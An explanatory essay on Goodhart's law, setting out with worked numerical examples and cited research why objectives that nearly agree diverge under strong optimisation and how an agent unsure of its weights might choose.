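# Conflicts between nearly aligned objectives under strong optimisation, and how an agent unsure of its own goals should act

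## Objectives, optimisation and what it means to be nearly aligned

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers all study situations in which an agent works towards one objective while somebody judges the result by another. An objective is whatever an agent or a designer is trying to bring about. Two objectives can agree about almost every outcome people have met so far and still disagree about which outcome is best. How much this disagreement matters depends on how strongly the agent optimises and what it can bring about. A related problem arises when a single agent does not know which of several similar objectives is its own.

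### A budget for parks and libraries

A town official has a budget of 100 to divide between parks and libraries. Each unit of money buys one unit of either, and the official may leave money unspent. Two residents, Ada and Ben, evaluate the plans. Both want more of each good, but Ada cares slightly more about parks and Ben slightly more about libraries. If a plan provides x units of parks and y units of libraries, their scores are:

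Ada: x + 0.9y

Ben: 0.9x + y

Each of these formulas is a utility function, meaning it assigns a number to every outcome. A plan with 60 units of parks and 30 of libraries, written (60, 30), scores 87 under Ada's function and 84 under Ben's. The plan (40, 20) scores 58 and 56, so both residents prefer (60, 30).

Ada and Ben rank two randomly drawn affordable plans the same way in about 14 cases out of 15. They disagree only when one plan has more parks, the other has more libraries, and the two differences nearly cancel. But their favourite plans, (100, 0) for Ada and (0, 100) for Ben, are as far apart as the budget permits.

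The reason lies in where the best plans sit. The feasible set is the set of all outcomes that the agent's resources and abilities can produce, which here means every plan costing 100 or less. Counted in whole units, there are 5,151 of them. Only 101 spend the entire budget, and these make up the Pareto frontier, the feasible outcomes at which nobody can improve one objective without worsening another. Along the frontier, each unit of money that moves from libraries to parks adds 0.1 to Ada's score and takes 0.1 from Ben's, so the two disagree about every pair of plans on it. Their agreement elsewhere comes largely from pairs in which one plan simply buys more. (The figures from here on allow fractions of a unit and treat all feasible plans as equally likely to be drawn.)

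Now suppose that the town will judge the official by Ben's scores, but the official has only Ada's to work from. Ben's objective is then the true objective, the one used to judge the final result. Ada's is a proxy, an objective that an agent optimises in place of the true one because the two usually agree. People often use proxies because the true objective is hard to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare.

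A proxy can leave out features that matter, give the right features the wrong weights, or track a different feature that happens to be correlated with the one people care about. Ada's function has the right features and slightly wrong weights. With this budget, fully optimising it leads to the same choice, (100, 0), as counting only parks and ignoring libraries, even though its fault seems the mildest of the three. This result depends on the frontier being a straight line. If the frontier bulged outwards, Ada's function would do better than a count of parks.

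Regret is the true value of the best feasible outcome minus the true value of the outcome chosen. Ben gives 100 to his favourite plan and 90 to Ada's, so the regret from choosing Ada's is 10. Neth calls this "ideal proxy loss" and distinguishes it from loss relative to the status quo. Whether the proxy did harm depends on the comparison, because an outcome can fall short of the best and still improve on the status quo. If the town starts at (50, 50), which Ben scores at 95, optimising Ada's function leaves him 5 worse off than doing nothing. If it starts at (30, 30), which he scores at 57, he gains 33, though the regret is still 10. Regret also limits the value of learning the true objective. By Ben's scoring, learning his exact weights and acting on them is worth at most 10.

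So far the official has found the best plan by Ada's standard. Real searches are usually less thorough. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours outcomes that score high on its objective, and one way to measure it is by the number of candidates. If the official draws some plans at random and adopts the one Ada scores highest, the winning plan scores, on average, as follows.

| Plans drawn | Ada's score | Ben's score |
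|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 10 | 91 | 89 |
| 100 | 97 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 90 |
| Every feasible plan | 100 | 90 |

Ben gains a lot from the first ten draws, because most random plans waste money and Ada's function detects waste very well. After that, the official keeps raising the proxy score, but Ben gains almost nothing more.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) instead describes pressure as a threshold, where the decision-maker permits only states whose proxy score reaches some level. If that level is 90 on Ada's scale, a tenth of the feasible plans qualify. Across all feasible plans, the correlation between the two residents' scores is 0.98. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.) Among the qualifying plans it is −0.03, which leaves no useful relation between the scores. The correlation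 fell only because the threshold removed the plans on which Ada and Ben agreed.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" when optimisation destroys the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy in this way, and they distinguish four kinds by mechanism. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to the law is in his paper on British monetary management, from a volume of papers on a 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart claimed that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which tightens a sentence from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996).

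### What the numbers in a utility function mean

The LessWrong reference page *utility function* describes utility as an abstract measure of how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to the other things it pursues. Ben's 90 and 100 therefore don't measure a quantity of utility contained in a plan, and doubling every number in his function would not change his choices.

Preferences between gambles determine which features of utility numbers are meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox rule for choice under uncertainty is to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a utility function can be derived from an agent's preferences. If those preferences between gambles satisfy four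 axioms of consistency, some utility function summarises them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Ben scores no spending at all at 0, parks only at 90 and libraries only at 100. He can choose either parks only for certain or a gamble that yields libraries only with probability p and nothing otherwise. He is indifferent when p is exactly 0.9, because the step from nothing to parks only is nine-tenths of the step from nothing to libraries only. If we double his scores and add 7, they become 7, 187 and 207. The steps are now 180 and 200, and their ratio is still 0.9. If u is a utility function for some agent, then so is any v = au + b with a greater than zero. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratio of one difference to another within a single function stays the same under every such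 change.

A regret of 10 means nothing by itself, since doubling Ben's function turns it into 20. It becomes meaningful when compared with another difference on Ben's scale. His scores over the feasible set run from 0 to 100, so following Ada loses him a tenth of that range, and that fraction is the same in any unit.

The more troublesome consequence is that Ada's and Ben's choices between gambles don't show how large one of her units is compared with one of his. Suppose the official tries to please both by adding the scores as written. The sum is 1.9x + 1.9y, and every plan that spends the full budget ties at 190. Then somebody restates Ada's function with all its numbers 1 per cent larger, which doesn't change her preferences. The sum becomes 1.91x + 1.909y, and the best plan now puts the entire budget into parks. If Ben's numbers are made 1 per cent larger instead, the whole budget goes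 to libraries, so the plan depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. To add utility functions, the official needs a normalisation, a rule that puts them all on one scale, and preferences between gambles can't supply that rule. An agent unsure whether its own weights are Ada's or Ben's faces the same difficulty.

The axioms also don't determine what the objective is. An official who maximises Ada's function satisfies all of them and still lets Ben down. Neth uses this point to argue that coherent preferences can't stand in for a well-chosen objective, since an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still pursue something terrible.

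### Three meanings of "nearly aligned"

People who call two objectives nearly aligned may be making any of three claims, which differ a good deal in what they rule out.

The weakest sense of near alignment is high correlation over ordinary outcomes. It is also the easiest to check, because it needs only a record of past cases and doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of either scale. But a correlation depends on the set of outcomes over which it is measured. Ada's and Ben's objectives have a correlation of 0.98 over the feasible set but exactly −1 along the frontier, and an official who optimises moves towards the frontier. Sometimes the outcomes reached by optimising also differ in kind from the ordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. Their readings may track wind damage for years and then stop doing so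 in a severe storm.

A different claim is that the error is small on almost all outcomes. This sounds much stronger, and against a weak search it is. Imagine that the official stops consulting Ada and uses a spreadsheet that reproduces Ben's scores perfectly, apart from one fault: it returns 1,000 for any plan that spends less than 0.1 in total. Such plans make up one in a million of the feasible set. The spreadsheet is exactly right about all the others, and its correlation with Ben's scores is 0.999, better than Ada's. An official who draws a thousand plans and adopts the top scorer has about one chance in a thousand of meeting the fault, and otherwise serves Ben nearly as well as anyone could. An official who draws ten million is almost certain to meet it, and will adopt a plan that provides practically nothing. The regret is then close to 100, ten times what Ada's function costs at its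 worst. "Almost all" says how often the error is large. It puts no limit on how large, and a hard search for high scores is also a search for errors that raise the score. (The phrase also presupposes some way of counting outcomes, and the plans that a strong optimiser reaches may be rare on one count and typical on another.)

The third claim is that the error is small on every feasible outcome. Ada's and Ben's scores differ by 0.1 times the gap between x and y, so they never differ by more than 10. Such a bound holds however strong the optimisation is, because no feasible outcome has a larger error for the search to find, and it limits regret to twice the largest error. Here that limit is 20 and the actual regret is 10.

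Even this claim has two limits. First, it compares numbers from two functions, so it makes sense only once both are on the same scale. A copy of Ben's function with every number multiplied by ten would be very inaccurate by this test, yet it would lead to identical choices. Second, an error that is small compared with the whole range of outcomes may be large compared with the differences between the good ones. An error of 10 is modest on a scale from 0 to 100, but Ben's scores on the frontier run only from 90 to 100. The error there is as large as the whole range, and the plan Ada likes best is the one Ben likes least among those that spend the full budget.

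### The two questions

From (30, 30), the official can follow Ada's function for a long way and make Ben better off at almost every step. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" when, near the starting point, whatever raises the proxy also raises true utility. It is hard to know where this stops being true. In the town it stops when the money runs out, but in general the point at which a small disagreement becomes harmful depends on the optimisation pressure, which of the three claims holds and the shape of the feasible set.

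The other question is how an agent should act when it is unsure of its own goals. Suppose Ben no longer judges the result, and the official, now acting on their own account, wants more parks and more libraries but does not know whether the right weights are Ada's or Ben's. The official gives each possibility a credence, or subjective probability, of one half, and the two functions keep the scale used above. The even split (50, 50) then has a regret of 5 whichever weights are right. Putting everything into parks has a regret of 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its expected regret is also 5.

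## Why the top scorers on one objective are seldom the top scorers on another

Ada and Ben disagreed about the best plans because both wanted the same limited money. The top scorers on two objectives also differ when nothing is scarce. Height helps in basketball and a fast serve helps in tennis, but the best basketball players are not the tallest, and the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. Lewis (2014) argues in *Why the tails come apart* that, in general, when two quantities have a correlation below 1, the most extreme cases on one are seldom the most extreme on the other.

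More may not always be better. Very tall players, for example, may lose agility. Lewis thinks such hidden costs are common but that the pattern doesn't need them, and he shows why with a toy model. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Ten people are four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread around an average) above average in intelligence. Because the group is so small, most of its members will be near average in conscientiousness. About 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 11 of them will also be at least two above average in conscientiousness. Adding the two scores gives these 11 people totals of 5 or more, against 4 for a typical member of the most intelligent group. So the richest person probably comes from the larger group, even though the ten are richer on average.

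### Selecting on one of two normal scores

If both scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, we can work out exactly what selecting on one does to the other. Let x and y be two such scores, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. Then

y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·z

where z is a third normal score that is independent of x. It stands for everything that affects y but not x. Because z averages 0 whatever x is, candidates with a first score of t have an average second score of r times t. If r is 0.9, a first score of 5 comes with a second score of 4.5 on average, and individual candidates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.44.

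Now suppose a selector keeps only the candidates whose first score passes a threshold, again with r at 0.9.

| Threshold on x | Share that pass | Average x | Average y | Correlation among those that pass | Chance that one of them also passes on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 0.68 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2.37 | 2.14 | 0.57 | 59% |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 3.28 | 2.95 | 0.48 | 45% |
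| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 4.23 | 3.80 | 0.41 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 5.19 | 4.67 | 0.35 | 23% |

The correlation falls because the threshold removes most of the variation in x. Among candidates above 3, x has a standard deviation of only 0.27, while the part of y that comes from z still has its full 0.44. Most of the variation in y within this group therefore comes from z, so the candidate with the highest x often does not have the highest y.

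The average second score, y, still rises at every step, and is always nine-tenths of what the selector would get by applying an equally strict threshold to y directly. Somebody who cares only about y and can see only x should still pick the candidate with the highest x. Lewis makes the same point with a toy model of basketball, in which a player who is 6 feet 11 inches tall is a better bet than one who is 6 feet 4. The weaker correlation makes it harder to tell the finalists apart, but they are still very good candidates.

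A negative correlation between two scores among the finalists need not mean that selection has gone wrong, because the finalists can still do well on both. A reader's comment under *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of school admission tests. Mathematical and verbal scores rise together across all pupils, but they can be negatively correlated within a single school, because the school admits people with similar totals. Suppose the two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and a school admits only those whose total is more than three standard deviations above average. The correlation among its pupils is about −0.65, yet they average 2.8 standard deviations above the mean on each test.

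For the same reason, a modest correlation is more useful than it looks. *Why correlation can tell us nothing about outperformance* (2019) concludes that a correlation of 0.5 has essentially no information about outliers. It is true that a candidate above 3 on x then has only a 6 per cent chance of exceeding 3 on y. But that is about 45 times the chance for a candidate drawn at random. (Lewis says that someone at +4 on a predictor will average +2 on the outcome when the R-square is 0.5. That figure belongs to a correlation of 0.5, for which the R-square is 0.25.)

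### How much of a high score is error

Harm requires something that the normal calculation leaves out. To see what it is, treat the first score as a proxy and write it as a sum:

proxy = true value + error

Assume for now that the error is independent of the true value. A very high proxy score could come from a high true value, a large error or some of each. The effect of strong selection depends on which of these is most likely.

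If a proxy score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. Each further unit of a normal quantity cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last, and fewer than 1 per cent of the values above 4 are also above 5. An extreme result in one part is therefore much less likely than a fairly large result in both.

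Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the probability density of large errors falls as 1/x⁴, an error of 11 is about two-thirds as likely as an error of 10. A true value of 0 with an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times as likely as an even split of 5 and 5. Strong selection on this proxy therefore mostly picks outcomes with large errors and ordinary true values.

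Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, turned this intuition into theorems. They assume that error and true value are independent and that optimisation works like a filter, keeping outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They then ask what happens as the threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential, as with normal or bounded errors, the average true value also rises without limit, provided that the true value has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value rises at first and then sinks back to the average for unselected outcomes. (Their exact condition on the error, "subexponential", is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.)

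Kwa and Thomas call this complete loss of the benefit "catastrophic". In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of them explains that they meant it to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model loses one skill entirely while learning another, and not to suggest a global disaster. Under their assumptions, selection never does worse on average than a random choice. For an error of any given size, the proxy exceeds t exactly when the true value exceeds t minus that error, and excluding true values below a minimum cannot lower their average.

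Exponential errors lie on the border between these cases. Each additional unit of error is rarer than the last by the same factor, so beyond a certain point stricter selection doesn't change the mix of goal values among the selected candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove this for a true goal that is uniform between 0 and 1. Once selection is strict enough, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the remaining candidates is exactly 0 and their average goal value stops changing, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, and use "strong" for cases where the correlation becomes negative.

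They obtain the strong form when the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution whose density falls as a fixed power of the error's size. Under a power law, candidates that need a larger error to pass the threshold tend to overshoot it by more. If the density falls as 1/x⁴, errors of at least 10 average 15, and errors of at least 9 average 13.5. Suppose the threshold on the proxy is 10. Candidates with a goal value of 0 need an error of at least 10, so those that pass have an average proxy score of 15. Candidates with a goal value of 1 need an error of at least 9, so those that pass have an average proxy score of 13.5 + 1 = 14.5. Among candidates that pass, a higher proxy score is therefore a sign of a lower goal value.

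El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case in which the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, so the correlation before selection is above 0.9999. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value climbs and then drops sharply to its level without selection. The correlation turns negative on the way and eventually returns to 0. Their "strong" law is thus compatible with the result of Kwa and Thomas, since the average loses its earlier gain but does not end up below where it started.

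How soon the relation between proxy and goal weakens as selection tightens depends on more than their initial correlation. For a bounded goal and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a selector using a proxy that correlates at 0.99 with the goal should keep at least the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula implies that the relation weakens at roughly one candidate in 50 billion. When they also gave the goal a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, the relation began to weaken only at about one candidate in 4 million, although the error was as small as in the plotted case.

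Simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) show how far these limiting results apply to searches of ordinary size. They use best-of-N selection, which draws N candidates, here up to 512, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising up to N = 512. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, it levelled off. The heavy-tailed errors came from Student's t distribution, whose power-law tails get thinner as its degrees-of-freedom parameter increases. With 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's true value eventually fell at all six correlations tested. Higher correlations only delayed the decline and made it shallower.

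With 30 degrees of freedom, however, the true value rose throughout, even though the tail is still a power law and will dominate in a large enough search. With 10, the results were borderline. The type of tail determines the outcome of an unlimited search, but a search that stops at 512 candidates may never reach the harmful region. Limiting the search in other ways can be less reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a common penalty used in AI training to keep a system close to its original behaviour can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

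### Errors that depend on the outcome

These results depend heavily on errors being independent of true value, and real errors often are not. Kwa and Thomas expect complicated plans to vary more in their true value and to be harder to evaluate, but they add that some very good plans, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check, may be unusually easy to evaluate. The dependence could therefore make selection either more or less safe.

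Selecting the top scorers can become much less safe even without heavy-tailed errors. Suppose firms' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and an investor's scores match them exactly except for firms with true values between −2 and −1. These firms, about 14 per cent of the total, have accounts that are hard to read, so their scores include a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The scores are unbiased for firms of every quality, and their overall correlation with true value is 0.8.

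Firms that score above 2 have an average true value of 1.6. The average falls to 0.5 for scores above 3, −1.0 above 4 and −1.25 above 5, which is far worse than a firm chosen at random. A good firm can score above 5 only if its true value is above 5, which happens once in 3.5 million. A weak firm with a true value of −1 needs an error above 6, or three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740. Choosing only the highest scorers therefore favours the firms that the investor understands least, and in this market those are bad firms.

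El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average goal value can fall without bound as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. In their example, the error averages 0 and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker for worse outcomes. Standard checks for bias and typical error size would not detect the problem. *Whether or Where?* also tests errors whose size varies between candidates. The largest fall in those simulations made the winner worse than a random candidate, and in one of the failing cases the proxy's accuracy at ranking candidates still reached 0.83.

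El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less artificial case, a recommendation algorithm that adjusts its suggestions to a user's replies. The suggestions gradually change what the user wants, and the proxy underestimates how strongly. They sampled 100,000 settings of the algorithm and scored each by the proxy and by the true goal. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best setting had a true score of 56,539. They call the example suggestive but not compelling evidence about practice, which seems right for a model with one user and one adjustable number.

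Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that under strong optimisation the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, since the gap between what developers intend and what a system does is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. This goes beyond the theorems, which prove that harmful cases exist but don't show how common they are. Settling that would take evidence about the errors of actual proxies. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, a claim with good support because two proxies with the same correlation can break down at very different points. Kwa and Thomas say they don't know whether true value is light-tailed or heavy-tailed in real life, so they recommend aiming for evaluators with light-tailed errors.

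### When extremes stay together

Tail dependence is the tendency of two quantities to reach their extremes together. Its usual measure is the chance that the second quantity passes a very high threshold given that the first has passed an equally rare one, in the limit as the thresholds rise. For normal scores with a correlation of 0.9, this chance is 73 per cent at a threshold of 1 and 23 per cent at a threshold of 5. Statisticians have known since 1960 that it falls to 0 in the limit for any normal pair with a correlation below 1, but some non-normal pairs with the same correlation behave in the opposite way.

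Suppose two insurers cover the same coastal town. Each firm's claims in a year equal the severity of the worst storm plus a smaller amount specific to that firm. Storm severity has a heavy tail, and exceeds any level s above 1 with probability 1/s³. The firm-specific amounts are normally distributed, with a spread that gives the two firms' claims a correlation of 0.9. When one firm's claims reach a level expected once in 740 years, the other's also reach that level with a probability of about 95 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for two normal variables with the same correlation. At a level expected once in 3.5 million years, the probability is above 99 per cent, compared with 23 per cent. The probabilities are higher for the insurers because claims that large almost always come from a severe storm, which hits both firms.

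A proxy can remain reliable under strong selection if the true value has a heavier tail than the error, because an extreme proxy score then almost always comes from an extreme true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this case, if both follow power laws, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. An investor looking for the few firms that will grow a thousandfold may be in this position, if no firm can look that good by mistake.

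The result therefore depends strongly on which component has the heavy tail. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) uses the same fact to estimate the effect of a treatment when a hidden cause influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the treatment's own random variation has a heavy tail and the hidden cause is normally distributed, very large treatment values come from that variation alone, so the hidden cause does not bias an estimate based on them. If all the variables are normal, the hidden cause grows in proportion to the treatment and biases the estimate.

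Tail dependence is hard to rely on because ordinary data contain little information about it. A record of 1,000 cases would give a fair estimate of the correlation for both the insurers and the normal pair, but it would contain only one or two cases beyond the one-in-740 threshold, where the two start to look very different.

### Leaving the range where the objectives agreed

So far the relation between proxy and goal has been fixed, and selection has only changed which of the proxy's errors turn up. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting gap between proxy and goal regressional Goodhart, and regard it as unavoidable because any inexact measure must diverge from the goal in the tail. Their other three effects, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart, each involve a change in the relation.

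Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts to change the proxy instead of choosing among existing cases. A coach who recruits tall players gets better players on average, but putting the current team in platform shoes raises its height without improving its play. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which adds nothing to their learning. In a subtler version, the teacher trains general test-taking skill, which had been one reason scores on two different tests were correlated. Both scores may improve, but each now gives less information about the other.

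Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, recruits who know that the coach wants height may exaggerate theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. They also describe an agent that acts before the regulator chooses. It makes the proxy's errors large in the cases that suit it, so the regulator serves the agent's purposes by selecting high scores. The agent's own measure may correlate with its goal only among the cases that the regulator keeps.

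Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds, which can happen without an intervention or an opponent. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the world follows a single rule throughout, but people have learned a simplified version that is accurate only over the range they have seen. Suppose x doses of fertiliser improve a harvest by x − x²/20. A farmer who has tried only doses between 0 and 1 can fit a straight line that is never wrong by more than 0.01 over that range, and will conclude that more is better. But the benefit peaks at 10 doses, is gone at 20 and becomes a loss of 15 at 30.

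In the other case, the rule itself changes beyond some point. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. No study of ordinary players would have predicted how badly he would play basketball, because their height doesn't come from such a disorder.

A limit on what is possible can have the same effect, even when the proxy and the goal are related in the simplest way. Suppose the two normal scores have a correlation of 0.9, but no outcome can lie more than 3 units from the average, so that x² + y² is never above 9. The correlation among the remaining outcomes is still about 0.88. Selecting for high x as a proxy for y works well at first, because the typical y is still nine-tenths of x up to an x of about 2.2. Beyond that point, the limit keeps y below nine-tenths of x. The largest possible y is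 1.66 when x is 2.5 and 1.08 when x is 2.8. When x reaches its maximum of 3, y can only be 0, which is the average for an outcome drawn at random.

Someone drawing outcomes at random would rarely notice this, because only about one draw in 10,000 has an x above 2.5, and about one in 9 million has an x above 2.8. An agent that can construct outcomes directly can go straight to the edge. There, the correlation between x and y no longer helps it, and the shape of the boundary determines how much y is left.

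## How limited resources turn agreement into conflict

Ada's and Ben's objectives came into conflict without any random error, because the money ran out. While some was left, the official could make further gains for both, but on the Pareto frontier every further gain for one was a loss for the other. Strong optimisation has this effect wherever resources are limited, because it uses up whatever is spare and leaves only trade-offs.

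Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* explains this with an old story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners judged the factory by the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The planners wanted economic value, which depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Counting nails is a good way to decide how many machines to run, because an extra machine adds nails without changing their size or strength, but it is a bad way to choose a mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails of lower quality.

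Even with moulds, the harm depends on where the factory starts. A mould picked at random is as likely to be too big as too small, and a factory making nails too big to use would benefit from shrinking it. Wentworth expects most real organisations to start at or near the Pareto frontier, because everyone quickly agrees to changes that improve one performance measure and harm none, which leaves only the trade-offs to argue about. Sales wants more nails, quality assurance wants better ones, and they settle on a compromise that probably isn't the best one. From that point, raising the count must harm size or strength. If the compromise put too much weight on quality, making more nails may still help for a while, but enough pressure to raise the count will push the factory past the best mix and leave it worse off.

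Wentworth offers no data on how many organisations are near the frontier, and some surely waste resources that nobody counts. But his argument does explain how people can come to trust a proxy that later fails. A reader's comment under *Constructing Goodhart* gives a small model. Someone wants to maximise x + y but can measure only x, and x² + y² must equal 2. The best point is (1, 1), where the total is 2, but maximising x leads to (1.41, 0), where the total is 1.41. A reply points out that x² + y² should be at most 2, not exactly 2. Raising x does help in the interior, and without that region nobody would have thought x a good proxy.

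### How the shape of the frontier sets the loss

Suppose that the true objective is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y, which has the two weights the wrong way round. If the feasible outcomes fill a quarter-circle, with x² + y² at most 1, the best outcome is about (0.89, 0.45) and has a true value of 2.24. Maximising the proxy leads to (0.45, 0.89), with a true value of 1.79, or 80 per cent of the best. If the frontier is the straight line x + y = 1, the best outcome is (1, 0), but maximising the proxy leads to (0, 1). The true value is then 1 instead of 2, so only 50 per cent is left. (These percentages count from the value of having none of either good, and a different zero point would change them.)

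The results differ because of the rate at which the agent can exchange one good for the other. On the straight line, the rate is one for one everywhere. The proxy x + 2y rises with every unit of x exchanged for y, so the agent keeps exchanging until x runs out. The proxy x + 1.01y rises by only 0.01 per unit, but it leads to the same corner, so a tiny difference in weights can move the choice a long way.

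On the quarter-circle, giving up a little x gains a lot of y near (1, 0) and almost none near (0, 1). The agent stops where the frontier's exchange rate matches the ratio of the proxy's weights, so a small change in the weights moves the stopping point only slightly. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) uses this smoothness to prove that, for feasible sets shaped like balls or ellipsoids, the regret from using learned weights falls faster with more data than the paper's bound for feasible sets in general.

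A large change in the choice can cause only a small loss in true value. If the true value is 1.01x + y and the proxy is x + 1.01y, maximising the proxy on the straight frontier leads to the wrong end of the line, but the true value falls only from 1.01 to 1. The true value is linear with nearly equal weights, so it hardly changes along the frontier.

Now suppose the true value is √x + √y, which has diminishing returns: each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The best outcome on the straight frontier is the even split, worth 1.41. Because the proxy x + 1.01y leaves out the diminishing returns, maximising it still leads to (0, 1), which is worth 1, a loss of 29 per cent. Yet the proxy would look excellent in a test, since its correlation with the true value over the whole feasible set is 0.94. At the even split, a little more of either good adds the same value, so anyone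 who measured the value of small changes there would arrive at almost exactly these weights.

| True value | Proxy | Loss on the straight frontier | Loss on the quarter-circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | x + 2y | 50% | 20% |
| 0.9x + y (Ben) | x + 0.9y (Ada) | 10% | 0.6% |
| √x + √y | x + 1.01y | 29% | Less than 0.01% |

The quarter-circle helps most when the weights are nearly right. If both objectives are linear, we can draw each pair of weights as an arrow, and the fraction of value kept is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For small angles, such as the 6 degrees between Ada's and Ben's arrows, halving the angle cuts the loss to about a quarter.

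Economists have a similar formula for incentive pay. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, considers a firm that pays a worker by a measure whose weights differ from the firm's own. Effort on each task costs the worker half its square. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the surplus is the best possible surplus multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. With the swapped weights of 2 and 1, the surplus is 64 per cent of the best possible. The loss is larger than the 20 per cent above because total effort isn't fixed here, so under a distorted measure the worker does less work as well as the wrong mix.

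Budde then shows how much this depends on how doing one task affects the effort needed for another. Suppose a firm values only one task but can measure only the sum of two. If the tasks are independent, half of the best possible surplus remains. If doing one task makes the other easier, three-quarters remains, because even a firm with a perfect measure would want some of both. The measure is equally distorted in both cases, but in the second it leads to work closer to what the firm wants.

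Straight-sided feasible sets are less dangerous on average than their sudden jumps suggest, at least when true value is linear. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) studies decisions of this kind. To illustrate its result with the town, suppose that a unit of libraries is worth 1, a unit of parks is equally likely to be worth anything between 0.5 and 1.5, and the official always overestimates parks by 0.1. The error changes the decision only when parks are really worth between 0.9 and 1, which happens one time in ten. With a budget of 100, each wrong decision loses 5 in value on average, so the expected regret is 0.5. If the error shrinks to 0.01, the decision changes one time in a hundred and the average loss when it does is 0.5, so the expected regret falls to 0.005.

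Cutting the error to a tenth therefore cuts the expected regret to a hundredth. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove that small errors follow this square law under some smoothness assumptions, and their simulations with a triangle, a pentagon and a cube matched it closely. The result should reassure someone who makes many different decisions, but less so someone who faces the same near-tie repeatedly. It also doesn't cover true values with diminishing returns, for which jumping to the wrong corner can cause a large loss however small the error in the weights.

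### Ways to serve two objectives at once

An official who knows both Ada's and Ben's functions can try to serve both, but needs a rule for choosing a point on the frontier. *SURF* (2026) lists several widely used rules, including weighted sums and floors, and mentions that developers need such rules to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in language models, among other uses.

With a weighted sum, the official multiplies each score by a weight and maximises the total. With a floor, the official maximises one score while keeping the other above some level. The official can also maximise the lower score or the product of the two scores. If the official spends x of the budget of 100 on parks and the rest on libraries, Ada's score is 90 + 0.1x and Ben's is 100 − 0.1x. The rules then give the following plans, again with parks first.

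| Rule | Plan chosen | Plan chosen if all Ada's numbers double |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum, with equal weights | Any plan that spends everything | (100, 0) |
| Keep Ben at 97 or above and maximise Ada's score | (30, 70) | (30, 70) |
| Maximise the lower score | (50, 50) | (0, 100) |
| Maximise the product | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |

The sum again depends on arbitrary units, since doubling Ada's numbers gives her everything she asked for. Under the rule that maximises the lower score, the same doubling gives Ben everything he asked for, because his score is now always the lower one.

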